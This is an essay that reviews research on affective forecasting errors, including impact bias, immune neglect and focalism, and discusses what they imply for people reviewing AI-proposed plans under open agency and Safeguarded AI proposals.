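# Affective forecasting errors as evidence on how people judge unfamiliar outcomes

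## Predicting feelings, and where the review of AI plans depends on it

Affective forecasting is the prediction of how oneself or someone else will feel in a future situation. Psychologists and economists began studying it in the early 1990s. At first they mostly collected predictions. Later they also asked people how they felt after the event and compared their answers with the predictions. These comparisons found recurring errors but also a good deal of accuracy. Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Affective Forecasting*, assume that people rely on such predictions when they choose a spouse or a career. Under some proposals for using advanced AI, people would also decide whether to accept a future that an AI system has planned.

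A reviewer is a person who has to judge whether the outcome of a plan is desirable. She might read a description of her region in thirty years, when machines do all the paid work, every adult receives the same income, and most of the old office districts have become parks. She must then accept or reject the plan.

The reviewer's yes or no combines her answers to three questions. The first is what will happen if the plan goes ahead, including whether residents' income will keep up with prices and whether people who used to meet at work will still meet. The second is how the residents will feel living that way, and the third is whether the result is good. Someone might reject a plan for a contented region because its residents would no longer have a say in how it runs, or accept a harder life because it is fair. Affective forecasting research bears on the question about feelings. It cannot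 settle what is good, and it provides little evidence about whether the machines will work.

A mistake about what will happen easily becomes a mistake about feelings. Wilson and Gilbert describe a study in which Woodzicka and LaFrance told women about a job interview with sexually harassing questions and asked how they would react. The women mostly expected to feel anger and little fear. Sixty-eight percent said they would refuse to answer at least one of the three questions, and 28 percent said they would confront the interviewer or leave. Other women then faced the same questions in an actual interview. All of them answered every question, and their main emotion was fear. The forecasters had imagined a scene in which confrontation was easy. Wilson and Gilbert call this misconstrual. They see no limit to how large the resulting errors can be, and no reason for the errors to be consistently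 in one direction.

### What a forecast contains

Wilson and Gilbert split an affective forecast into four parts: valence (whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant), the specific emotion, its intensity and its duration.

People usually predict correctly whether an event will make them feel good or bad (the valence of the feeling). In one experiment, college students competed with another student of the same sex for a hypothetical date. The experimenters chose the winners at random, and a separate group only predicted their mood after winning or losing. Every forecaster expected to be in a better mood after a win, and winners were in a better mood on average, but the forecasters misjudged the size of the effect. Wilson and Gilbert add that predictions of valence are most reliable for kinds of events people have experienced. Someone who expects to enjoy a first roller coaster ride may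 find it horrible.

People also predict specific emotions fairly well in simple cases. People who read descriptions of pictures knew that a snarling wolf would frighten them more than kissing lovers would, and that a filthy toilet would disgust them more than the wolf. Mixed feelings may be harder to predict, especially far in advance. When Liberman, Sagristano and Trope asked people to imagine a good day, they described fun with friends and a chemistry test if the day was tomorrow, but only the fun if it was a year away.

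Most of the recorded errors concern how intense a feeling will be or how long it will last. A forecaster can misjudge how fast a feeling rises, how strong it is at its peak, or how fast it fades. If researchers measure the feeling only once, say a week after the event, they cannot tell whether people overestimated the peak or underestimated the fading. Wilson and Gilbert therefore use one broad term, impact bias, for overestimating how strongly or how long an event will affect feelings. Later researchers dispute how large this bias is.

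### Measuring the error

The basic measure is a subtraction:

error = predicted feeling − reported feeling

Suppose a person predicts how she will feel on the evening after each of three events, and then reports how she does feel that evening. She rates both on a scale from 0 (very bad) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (very good). The numbers are invented.

| Event | Predicted | Reported | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
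| Promotion | 90 | 70 | +20 |
| Dinner with in-laws | 60 | 55 | +5 |
| Failed driving test | 10 | 35 | −25 |

Absolute accuracy is how close the predicted level is to the reported level. Hers is poor, because she misses by about 17 points on average, ignoring the signs. Her overestimates and underestimates cancel out exactly, so her average signed error is zero, which shows that a mean error near zero is weak evidence of accuracy. Relative accuracy is how well predictions track which events feel better or worse than others, and researchers usually measure it with a correlation. Hers is almost perfect, about 0.998, because she put the events in the right order with nearly the right spacing.

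A forecaster who predicted 55 for all three evenings would miss by only about 12 points on average, and so beat her on absolute accuracy, but his predictions would be useless for choosing between them.

The sign of an error also needs careful interpretation, because the scale runs from bad to good. She overestimated the impact of both the promotion and the failed test, but one error is positive and the other negative. Published results can be misread in the same way. Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, asked people to name a personal event about four weeks away and predict how they would feel shortly after it, from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good). They phoned within eight hours of the event. The 295 people in the final sample predicted 6.99 on average and reported 7.49. Christophe and Hansenne call this underestimation, and they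 found more of it for negative events. But on their scale, "underestimating" a bad event means that it felt less bad than expected, which most of the literature would count as overestimating its impact. Predicted and reported scores also correlated significantly, so the predictions showed relative accuracy even though they were too low on average.

Researchers can compute relative accuracy across people as well as across events. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* summarises a reanalysis of this kind by Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling, covering 16 studies and 1,074 participants. People did better on relative accuracy than on average absolute accuracy. Gosling's example is an HIV clinic whose clients generally take a positive result less badly than they expected. The clinic could still use their forecasts to identify who will take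 it worst and prepare those clients first.

Reviewers need only relative accuracy to rank two plans, but they also need absolute accuracy to accept or reject a single plan against a minimum standard.

### What counts as the reported feeling

All of this treats the later report as the truth, and there are several kinds of report.

Momentary reports record feelings as they occur, for example through short questionnaires during ordinary days. Retrospective reports are made later from memory, and the two can differ. Wilson and Gilbert cite work by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues which found that the pain patients feel during a colonoscopy depends on how long it lasts, but their later accounts depend heavily on the worst moment and the end, and hardly at all on whether it took 20 minutes or 30. In another study they cite, many women recalled worse moods during their periods, but their own daily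 ratings over several weeks showed no difference.

Life satisfaction is a judgement of one's life as a whole, so a person can rate her life highly on a day when she feels miserable. Many affective forecasting studies measure something between this judgement and momentary feeling, using a single question about how happy people are "in general these days". Answers to it correlate well with longer happiness scales.

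How people feel in general can also differ from how they feel about one event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, cite electronic diaries that people kept a few months before and a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The emotions people recorded did not differ between the two periods. But when researchers asked about the attacks themselves, the same people reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger. A prediction of lasting distress would look right judged by those answers but wrong judged by the diaries.

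### Two ways to run the comparison

In one design, used by Christophe and Hansenne, the same people predict their feelings and later report them. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* also used this design, with participants repeatedly forecasting their feelings for the next day and for the week over seven days. In a second study, a 14-day diary, participants forecast their reaction to an unpleasant event they expected each day. Because each forecast has a matching report, researchers can compute relative accuracy directly. The drawback is that making a forecast may shift the experience toward it. In an experiment with six cartoons, viewers with no expectations found the last three less funny than the first three. Viewers who had heard that earlier participants found all six very funny rated the last three as highly as the first three, and a hidden camera recorded more amusement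 on their faces.

The other design compares forecasters with different people who live through the event, as in the dating game. Making a forecast therefore cannot influence the later reports, and random assignment makes the groups comparable. One version of the dating game also tested whether the gap only reflects how people use rating scales. Everyone could take a supposedly mood-enhancing herbal drug, and forecasters who imagined losing chose a significantly higher dose than people who had lost.

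Researchers cannot randomly assign people to many important events, such as serious illness or a new political system. They instead compare forecasters with people who happen to have had the experience, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Neither random assignment nor this comparison is possible when people are deciding about a future that nobody has yet lived in.

### Where people judge outcomes in an open agency

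Much of the older writing on AI risk pictures a single powerful agent that holds its own goals, makes its own plans and acts on them. Eric Drexler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposes to divide that work. In what he calls an open agency, separate AI systems and people propose, evaluate and carry out plans. It runs roughly like this:

1. People give a goal to several generative models, which produce many different plans. Most of the plans go no further.
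2. Independent critics compare the plans and help to select one.
3. Various task-oriented agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, within budgets and schedules.
4. Independent monitors evaluate the results and guide revision of the plan.

Drexler describes roles, and a very capable AI model could fill any of them, including the critic's, so his scheme doesn't determine how much a human reviewer has to do. But he wants it for tasks that combine human guidance with delegation, and he expects people to keep directing the systems. People would then still judge outcomes when they choose goals, select among plans and revise them along the way. Incremental action helps with revision because, once a first step is in place, the people living with it can report how they feel about it, so nobody has to forecast those feelings.

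Drexler's examples include building a factory and developing a drug. Predicted feelings hardly matter in these cases, but they become more important as plans affect more of people's daily lives.

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, took the name and many high-level ideas for his proposal from Drexler, according to Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Dalrymple proofread. His draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, gave human preferences a more formal role. AI services called elicitors would help stakeholders express what they want in the formal language of a detailed world-model. Some elicitors would search for futures that satisfy everything people had asked for so far but that people would still strongly disapprove of. A bargaining solver would then calculate each candidate policy's value to each stakeholder and pick one that couldn't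 be made better for anyone without making someone else worse off. Finally, stakeholders would read reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, and decide collectively, perhaps by weighted majority vote, whether to deploy it.

People judge unfamiliar futures at least twice in this scheme, first when an elicitor shows them a strange world and again at the final vote. The bargaining also requires working out how much each party would gain or lose from each outcome. Kolly and Segerie list how to do this as an open problem, along with who the stakeholders would be.

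davidad did not trust these judgements much. In a comment under the draft he called people's informal ways of evaluating outcomes "buggy and inconsistent". His answer was to ask less of them: find a formal property that limits some of the worst outcomes and guarantees a minimum of good ones, such as resources for at least one's previous standard of living. Kolly and Segerie give his analogy of protecting someone's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, which takes no understanding of music. That narrows the job considerably, though someone still has to decide which properties belong on the list.

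Neither proposal is about affective forecasting, so the idea that reviewers would consult predicted feelings is an inference. But approving a way of life seems to require some guess at what living it would be like.

In March 2024 davidad marked the draft as largely outdated by his thesis for Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which he still considered an open agency architecture. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA said that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, and that it would shift its effort from specialised AI systems to general tools for mathematical verification. ARIA (2026) reported that by April 2026 davidad had handed over to Nora Ammann after almost three years as director. He remains a technical advisor. As of October 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £59 million in funding for the programme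 and describes eight funded projects in cybersecurity, its main application. The programme is due to end at the close of 2027.

The new version still relies on human judgement, but on a smaller scale. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications, the formal statements of what a system may and may not do. People have to write and audit these. She wants tools that help stakeholders articulate their goals, and fair ways to combine preferences about acceptable risk, so that specifications end up "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". For a power grid, that might mean asking people, most of whom have experienced a blackout, how much risk of another they would tolerate.

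## Break-ups and denied tenure: overlooking how people cope

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) first compares how happy students expected to be after a break-up with how happy other students were after one. Early in the autumn term, 571 psychology students at the University of Texas at Austin rated their general happiness from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy), and 532 gave complete answers. The 194 who had never had a break-up rated their present happiness at 5.27 and predicted 3.89 for two months after one. The 36 students whose relationship had ended within the past two months reported 5.42, and the 302 with an older break-up reported 5.46. Both groups were about as happy as the students who had never had a break-up.

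Predictions about starting a relationship were accurate. The 334 single students averaged 5.17 and predicted an average of 5.79 if they were six months into a relationship. Students who had been in a relationship for six months or less reported 5.91, and those in longer relationships reported 5.71. Neither figure differed significantly from the prediction.

However, the people who made predictions were not the people who reported how they felt, and this matters more for the break-ups than for tenure. Students who have never had a break-up may be the ones who would take it worst, and so hold on to their partners. Forecasters may also have imagined being left, while some of the students with a recent break-up had ended the relationship themselves.

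### The tenure study

The second study avoided the problem of people who had chosen the bad event, because hardly any assistant professor wants to be denied tenure (a permanent post). Gilbert and colleagues wrote to everyone except psychologists whom the university's College of Liberal Arts had considered for tenure between 1984 and 1994, and to current assistant professors who were not up for a decision that year. Replies came from 33 of the 97 current assistant professors, 47 of the 92 people who had received tenure and 20 of the 31 who had not.

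The current assistant professors predicted how happy they would be in general after each outcome, from the moment they heard the decision up to ten years later. Too few people had received a decision in any single year for a year-by-year comparison, so the researchers averaged the answers over two periods. All the predictions below come from the same 33 people.

| Outcome and time since | Predicted | Reported | Number reporting |
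| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenure, years 1–5 | 5.90 | 5.24 | 25 |
| No tenure, years 1–5 | 3.42 | 4.71 | 7 |
| Tenure, years 6–10 | 5.65 | 5.82 | 22 |
| No tenure, years 6–10 | 4.97 | 5.23 | 13 |

For the first five years, the assistant professors expected tenure to make a difference of about 2.5 points. The actual difference between people who had received tenure and people who had been denied it was about half a point, and not statistically significant. For the later years, the predictions were about right. So the assistant professors knew they would get over a refusal, but they thought it would take longer than it apparently does.

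The tenure study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The figure for recent tenure denials comes from only seven people, and the forecasting errors for the first five years are barely statistically significant. Gilbert and colleagues warn against concluding from such small numbers that tenure makes no difference to happiness. A third of the people without tenure did not reply, and they may have been less happy than those who did.

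A third study followed the same people over time. The researchers questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, had rated their happiness at 5.00 and predicted 4.07 if she lost, but they reported 5.33. Their rating of how good a governor the winner, George W. Bush, would be also rose from 2.93 to 3.60, although they had predicted no change and he had not yet taken office. The sample is tiny, and the paper gives the number of Richards supporters as ten in one place and fifteen in another, but their improved opinion of Bush may help explain why they felt better than they had expected.

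### A rejection that is easy to explain away

Several things could explain the gloomy forecasts in these field studies. People may have imagined a worse break-up than a typical one, or overlooked how much else would happen in the meantime (focalism). Gilbert and colleagues therefore staged a rejection in the laboratory, where forecasters knew the details and had to predict their feelings only ten minutes ahead.

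The participants were 91 female students, 13 of whom the researchers later excluded, mostly because they had become suspicious. Each woman heard that she could earn $25 by trying products or advertisements, but that business students in the next room would first decide whether she was suitable. She read her answers to 15 questions into a microphone. For half the women, one business student would decide alone, and the questions had little to do with the job. For the other half, three business students would reject an applicant only if each independently found her unfit, and every question came with an explanation of its relevance. Half of each group then predicted how they would feel immediately after a rejection and ten minutes later, before all the women received a rejection letter.

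The table covers the 39 women who made predictions. The figures are changes in happiness since they arrived, on a ten-point scale.

| | Predicted | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One poorly informed judge, immediately | −2.10 | −0.40 |
| Three informed judges, immediately | −2.11 | −0.68 |
| One poorly informed judge, after 10 minutes | −1.90 | 0.00 |
| Three informed judges, after 10 minutes | −2.00 | −1.26 |

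After ten minutes, women rejected by one poorly informed judge were as happy as when they arrived, while women rejected by the panel felt worse. The difference between the groups was significant, and nobody had predicted it. Women who had made no predictions reported much the same feelings, so predicting had not noticeably influenced the later answers.

The women's predictions were far too gloomy even for how they would feel immediately after being rejected, before they had much time to find excuses. Overlooked coping therefore explains why they failed to distinguish between the two rejections better than it explains why they dreaded both so much. Gilbert and colleagues accept that other causes probably contributed. Their case also depends on planned comparisons between particular groups, because the test for a three-way interaction between judges, timing, and prediction versus experience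 was not significant (p = 0.18). A unanimous verdict from three informed judges is also better evidence of being unsuitable, so some of the women may simply have reasoned well.

Two further experiments used the same logic. In one, students heard that they had the dullest of three personality types. Those who thought well of themselves felt better five minutes later if a computer program had classified them than if two experienced clinicians had (5.31 against 3.80 out of 7), but these groups had only 13 and 5 people. In the other, women read about a baby who suffocated in a collapsed playpen, and were less upset when they could blame the parents and the babysitter. Forecasters did not predict a significant difference between the two versions of either experiment.

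### Why coping is missing from the forecast

Suppose a woman does not get a job she badly wanted. Because the news hurts, she starts looking for another way to see it. She might tell herself that the interviewer barely knew the field and that the commute would have been dreadful. A trivial disappointment would not have prompted this. How quickly she recovers depends partly on how many such reasons she can draw from the circumstances.

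She does not feel that she is consoling herself. She thinks she has realised what the job was really like, and if she caught herself making excuses, they would probably stop working. So when she next imagines a rejection, she pictures the pain of losing a job she still wants, but not the reasons she will find afterwards for wanting it less. Gilbert and colleagues call these ways of coping the "psychological immune system". They call the failure to foresee their effect "immune neglect".

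People easily spot the habit in their friends, so it is odd that they overlook it in themselves. The researchers guess that someone who rehearses her excuses beforehand may enjoy winning less as well as mind losing less, and that someone who knew how well she would cope might not try as hard. *Time heals all wounds?* (Crawford and Marsh, 2023) describes research on driving tests in which people expected their feelings to fade steadily, but they faded much faster. Experience doesn't seem to help much. In another study, people who had already failed a test forecast their feelings no more accurately than those who had not. Few people write down how bad they expect to feel, so they may never notice that they were wrong.

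A reviewer who reads that her profession will disappear would presumably have the same difficulty. She can learn from the plan what her income will be, but the plan cannot easily include the reasons she would later find for not missing the work.

### Why good events should be different

Immune neglect should make people overestimate how bad they will feel after bad events, but not how good they will feel after good ones, because people who get what they wanted have no distress to explain away. When Gilbert and colleagues pooled their three field studies, the overestimate had an average effect size of about 0.4 (expressed as a correlation) for bad events, compared with 0.02 to 0.12 for good events.

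The break-up study fits this explanation well, but the tenure study fits it less well. In the first five years, people with tenure were 0.66 points less happy than the assistant professors had predicted, so forecasts of a good event were wrong too. The error for people denied tenure was about twice as large.

People could also exaggerate their reactions to bad events more than to good ones without immune neglect. Losses tend to affect people more than gains of the same size, so the bad events may have been bigger events for the people making the forecasts. A student who starts at 5.2 out of 7 also has less than two points to gain and more than four to lose, which leaves more room to exaggerate a fall than a rise. People may also correct hopeful forecasts sooner through experience, since they seek out what they expect to enjoy and avoid what they dread. The laboratory studies are better evidence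 for immune neglect because they compared one bad event with another.

Research on memory gives the asymmetry some independent support. Crawford and Marsh review studies in which unpleasant feelings attached to memories faded faster and further than pleasant ones. In their own studies, participants expected the opposite in the short term, though not in the long term. However, these findings concern feelings about a particular event, not general happiness.

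In a later article, Wilson and Gilbert describe the difference between negative and positive events as one of degree. They write that people fail to anticipate how quickly they will make sense of what happens to them, and that this is "especially true" of negative events, so people may make a similar mistake about positive ones.

### Keeping the option to change one's mind

People look for the good side of an outcome mostly after they can no longer change it. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, tested whether this makes a reversible choice less satisfying. They taught a photography course to 64 Harvard students, each of whom printed two favourite photographs and then had to give one up. Some students had a few days to swap the prints. The others were told that the print they gave up would be sent to England immediately.

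Over the next few days, students' preference for the print they had kept over the other one grew more if their choice was final than if they could still swap. The analysis left out the only student who asked to swap. The difference seemed to persist after the deadline, though by then it was just short of statistical significance. Other students, who only predicted their preferences, expected the chance to swap to make no difference. The comparison of real choices involved just 25 people, and those who knew their choice was final may have chosen more carefully.

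A second experiment addressed that objection. Sixty students ranked nine art posters and could take home either their third or their fourth choice. They learned only after picking a poster whether they could exchange it during the next month. Fifteen minutes later, students with a final choice ranked their poster higher than before, but students who could exchange theirs did not. Forecasters again expected no difference. When the researchers described both versions to 89 other students, 66.3 percent said they would rather take part in the one that allowed exchanges, in which people had ended up less pleased with their poster.

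Taking home the wrong poster does little harm. Gilbert and Ebert themselves say that reversibility is valuable when the consequences are unclear and a mistake could be dreadful, and that people may enjoy knowing they can change their minds, which is pleasant in itself. A reviewer of an untried way of life would have good reason to insist that residents be able to return to their old one, even if that made them slower to like the new one.

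### Before and after a policy takes effect

Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, studied whether people also come to accept political changes once they take effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes her three field studies from 2018. In the first, San Francisco residents surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began viewed it more favourably than residents surveyed just before. The groups were separate and small, with 29 people before the ban and 50 after, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*.

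The second study surveyed smokers in Ontario twice around a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. The 121 people who answered the second survey two days after the ban began said they had done less of their smoking in those places than they had originally reported. The 127 who answered it two days before the ban showed no such change. By adjusting their memories, the first group could feel that the law affected them little.

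Laurin registered the design and analysis of her third study in advance. She measured the attitudes of the same 621 Americans in early December 2016, in mid-January and during the three days after Donald Trump's first inauguration. Their attitudes became more positive once he was president, even among people who had preferred another candidate or thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. How real the presidency felt to them seemed to account for the change.

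None of these people predicted their own feelings, so the studies are evidence of rationalising but don't test immune neglect. They also measured attitudes to a policy or a politician, which can improve without people becoming happier in their daily lives. But the shifts came within days, before people had much experience of the change. Laurin concludes that polls taken beforehand will overestimate how much opposition remains afterwards.

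This complicates Drexler's idea of acting in increments. People might approve of a first step partly just because it is in force, and they might have come to approve of a worse step too.

How much people rationalise seems to depend on the person and the issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* contrasts two US Supreme Court decisions. Support for abortion rights rose in the year after Roe v. Wade, but attitudes shifted less after the court legalised same-sex marriage.

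## A football game and a move to California: overlooking the rest of life

The assistant professors also overestimated how happy tenure would make them. Immune neglect applies to bad news, so it cannot explain that error. In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) proposed that people think about one event and neglect everything else that will fill their lives, which they call focalism. Someone who imagines getting tenure pictures the letter and the relief, but not the chapter she still has to write or the car that needs a new battery. A month later, these will probably be on her mind more often than the letter.

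If they are right, people should make less extreme forecasts after thinking about an ordinary day. The researchers tested this on college football fans.

### How Saturday's game feels on Monday

One to two months before a November 1995 game between the University of Virginia and Virginia Tech, 88 fans at the two universities predicted how happy they would be in general, on a scale from 1 to 9, right after the game and on each of the next seven days. They made one set of predictions for a win and one for a loss. Before making these predictions, about half filled in a "diary" for a day that would come shortly after the game, which the researchers presented as part of a different project. These students estimated how many hours they would spend on ten activities, such as classes, meals and seeing friends, and then wrote down what they would probably be doing in each of the day's 24 hours.

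Fans who had filled in the diary predicted a smaller difference in happiness between winning and losing for the three days after the game than the other fans did. The two groups' forecasts for the day of the game did not reliably differ. Fans who had filled in the diary also expected to think less about the game on the following days, which seemed to partly explain their more moderate forecasts. Wilson and colleagues concede that students may instead have lowered their happiness forecasts first and then adjusted their estimates of how much they would think about the game.

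Moderate forecasts are more accurate only if the game really has little effect on happiness. To check this, the researchers asked 263 fans at the same universities to rate their happiness on Mondays or Tuesdays over five weeks in autumn 1997. Compared with a rating taken before those weeks, Virginia fans were 0.04 points less happy after wins and 0.13 points happier after losses. They were happiest after Thanksgiving weekend, when there was no game. Virginia Tech fans felt much the same whatever had happened. When Virginia beat Virginia Tech, the two groups' happiness differed by about 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Some students also listed what they had been thinking about that day, and only 3 of their 283 thoughts concerned Saturday's game.

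These were different fans in a different season, and the 1995 game may have mattered more to them. The researchers also did not ask anyone how they felt on Saturday night, so fans may have been right about how strongly they would feel then and wrong only about Monday.

In a third study, the same people predicted their happiness and later reported it. Twenty-seven Virginia fans made forecasts about two months before a 1996 game against North Carolina, and about half of them filled in the diary first. Virginia won, and on Sunday evening the fans opened an envelope and rated their happiness on a form that did not mention football at the start. The figures are changes from their happiness at the time of the forecast.

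| | Predicted after a win | Reported | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No diary | +1.43 | −0.14 | 1.57 |
| Diary | +0.08 | −0.54 | 0.62 |

The diary group's average error was about 60 percent smaller, but with so few people, the direct test of whether the diary improved accuracy was not significant (p = 0.10). A more focused test, of whether the average forecast made without a diary differed from the other three averages, was significant. The diary group also started out happier (7.46 against 6.71 on a nine-point scale), so it had less room to predict a rise. The starting difference was not significant, but it may have made the diary look somewhat more effective than it was.

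### Why an ordinary day might help

Thinking about an ordinary day could moderate a forecast in two ways. People may realise that other things will take their mind off the event, or they may expect other feelings to cancel out the feeling it causes, as when a dull afternoon of studying spoils the pleasure of a win.

Wilson and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by asking 73 students to imagine that a space shuttle had crashed into the Russian space station Mir, killing everyone on both. Some first filled in a diary that included pleasant and unpleasant activities, while others filled in a diary of neutral ones, such as cooking. If people expected pleasant moments to cancel out their sadness, the neutral diary should have had less effect. Both diaries made the forecasts less extreme by similar amounts, which suggests that distraction is enough. However, with about 24 students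 in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the diaries.

The last study addressed the concern that students had guessed what the diary was for. Its 62 participants imagined a happy end to a new war with Iraq. This time the diary covered a typical weekday, with no date to connect it to the forecast. Students without the diary expected their happiness to rise by 2.16 points on average, and those with it by 1.08. When asked, nobody in the diary group correctly guessed its purpose. Neither the crash nor the victory took place, so these two studies can show that the diary makes forecasts milder, but not that it makes them more accurate.

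### Californian winters

Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, studied the effect of where people live, which lasts longer than a football game. They surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in southern California. They randomly assigned some students to rate their satisfaction with their own lives from −5 to +5, first overall and then in 11 particular respects. Others rated how satisfied a student who shared their values and interests would be at one of the other universities.

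The table gives the difference between the regions, adjusted for the different make-up of the student bodies. A positive number favours California.

| | Students' own lives | Predicted by Midwesterners | Predicted by Californians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
| Overall climate | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
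| Job prospects | −0.13 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

Students in California and the Midwest were equally satisfied with their lives, but both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied. They were broadly right about the weather. Californians liked their winters far better than Midwesterners liked theirs, and Midwesterners had not simply got used to the cold. The students' mistake was to think that the weather would make much difference to satisfaction with life as a whole.

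Both groups of students also wrongly expected Californians to be happier than Midwesterners with their cultural opportunities and less happy with their safety. Students in the two regions were almost equally happy with their cultural opportunities, and Californians were happier with their safety. Schkade and Kahneman accept that Los Angeles has more cultural opportunities than Ann Arbor or Columbus, but suspect that residents seldom use them except when friends or relatives visit.

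To find out which aspects of life accounted for the expected gap in life satisfaction, they adjusted for students' ratings of one aspect at a time. The gap effectively disappeared when they adjusted for winter weather, summer weather, overall climate, outdoor activities or cultural opportunities. It remained when they adjusted for job prospects, studies, finances, safety or social life, which students had rated as more important to a person's satisfaction than climate and culture. So students' predictions followed the features that most obviously distinguish California from the Midwest rather than those they considered most important. This evidence is only correlational, because a student who already believed that Californians are happier might have rated California's weather and cultural opportunities more highly for that reason.

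The study did not follow anyone who moved. People who hate the cold may be more likely to choose a Californian university, which would leave the Midwest with those who mind it least. The finding is also about life satisfaction, not momentary feelings. Schkade and Kahneman think the climate produces differences in pleasant and unpleasant experience, but that people don't think about it when they judge their lives. If students had been asked how they felt at that moment on a February morning, those in California might well have reported feeling better.

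### The wrong weight

The football fans and the students could have known the relevant facts and still made the same mistake. As a simplification, the effect of one change on a person's overall happiness is a product:

effect = difference the change makes to one part of life × weight of that part in the whole

Suppose winter weather is four points better in California. If a forecaster gives weather 15 percent of the weight when she judges life there, she will predict a gain of 0.6 points. If residents give it one percent when they judge their own lives, the gain is 0.04 points. These weights are invented, but they produce roughly the predicted and reported gaps in the survey. The forecaster was right about the four-point difference in weather, so more information about winters would not have helped her.

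People get the weights wrong because, when they forecast, they focus on whatever is changing. People comparing California with Michigan think about the weather, but people who live in either place spend most of the day thinking about other things. Students rating someone in another region considered climate slightly more important to well-being (3.28 out of 5) than students rating someone in their own region did (3.06). Schkade and Kahneman call this error a focusing illusion.

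Attention can distort judgements of the present too. Schkade and Kahneman cite a study by Schwarz, Strack and colleagues in which college students reported how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the answers were barely related (a correlation of 0.12). When the dating question came first, the correlation rose to 0.66. The order of the questions changed what students were thinking about when they judged their happiness, but not how many dates they had had.

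People seem to weigh the parts of a life differently when they are familiar with it. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students how often paraplegics are in good and bad moods. Students who had never known a paraplegic guessed a bad mood 43 percent of the time and a good one 32 percent. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 20 percent and 53 percent. The researchers suggest that people who have never known a paraplegic imagine becoming one, when the disability takes up most of a person's attention, rather than having been one for years. However, the students were not randomly assigned to know a paraplegic, and friends may see someone mostly on good days.

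Schkade and Kahneman end by warning that "Nothing that you focus on will make as much difference as you think." That is too strong, even on their own account. If the error comes from giving something the wrong weight, people should underestimate its effect when daily life keeps reminding them of it. People did underestimate how bad they would feel about a break-up when they reported their feelings on Valentine's Day, but not when they reported them a week earlier. How often they thought about the break-up accounted for the difference.

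### Later tests of the diary

Before the 2004 US presidential election, 57 students at Michigan State University predicted how happy they would be two weeks after it, compared with their own average. Half first spent three minutes listing what they did on a typical weekday, then rated how long each activity took and how much they enjoyed it. Among the 37 supporters of John Kerry, who lost, those who hadn't made the list expected their happiness to fall by 2.61 points, and it fell by 0.94. Those who had made the list expected it to fall by 0.89 points, and it fell by 0.63. George W. Bush's supporters made fairly accurate forecasts even without the list, so the exercise had little error to correct.

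This is better evidence than the North Carolina game, because the event mattered more and the diary clearly reduced the error, but it covers only one election and 37 disappointed students. Kerry supporters who considered the election more important predicted that they would feel worse, but did not report feeling significantly worse, so their errors were larger. This counts against the idea that people forecast more carefully when more is at stake.

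A general reminder that life goes on may not be enough to make people's forecasts less extreme. In *Why can't people predict their emotions?*, Ayton, Pott and Elwakili (2007) compared exercises that made people think about the future in concrete or more abstract terms. Only the concrete version made forecasts less extreme.

Sevdalis and Harvey (2009), in *Reducing the impact bias in judgments of post-decisional affect*, doubt that the diary works by reminding people of other events. They asked 96 students to recall a decision they regretted and rate their regret from 1 to 5. Before giving the rating, some listed other events from the same period, some solved 13 easy anagrams, and the rest did neither. Regret averaged 4.31 without a task, 3.69 after the diary and 3.59 after the anagrams, which don't remind people of other events. In a further experiment, filling in a mood questionnaire had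 a similar effect. Sevdalis and Harvey argue that any task of this kind interferes with the mental work of judging a feeling, so ratings stay closer to the middle of the scale.

If they are right, the diary makes people's forecasts milder without making them better informed. But their participants were judging past decisions, not predicting feelings, and did the extra task between recalling the decision and rating it. In the football studies, participants did the diary before the questions about the game. The ratings also don't always stop near the middle, since average disappointment in the further experiment was 4.10 without any task and 2.14 after the diary, well below the midpoint of 3. The Michigan State study also counts somewhat against interference. Students who could hold more information in mind did not make more extreme forecasts, and those who listed more activities tended to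 make smaller errors, though this second result was not significant.

Forecasts made without a specific event in mind fit the original explanation better. In *Biased Affective Forecasting*, participants predicted their general mood over two weeks fairly well, and their errors were toward pessimism. *Focalism* would predict this, since they had no single event to dwell on. Anagrams may lower ratings for a separate reason, and the diary could work in both ways at once.

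### When the ordinary day changes too

Wilson and colleagues warn that the diary may not correct forecasts about major events such as winning the lottery or becoming paralysed. They also suspect that focalism is worse for the distant future, though they know of no direct test. People expect next week to be crowded with appointments but tend to imagine a day next year as if it contained little besides the event.

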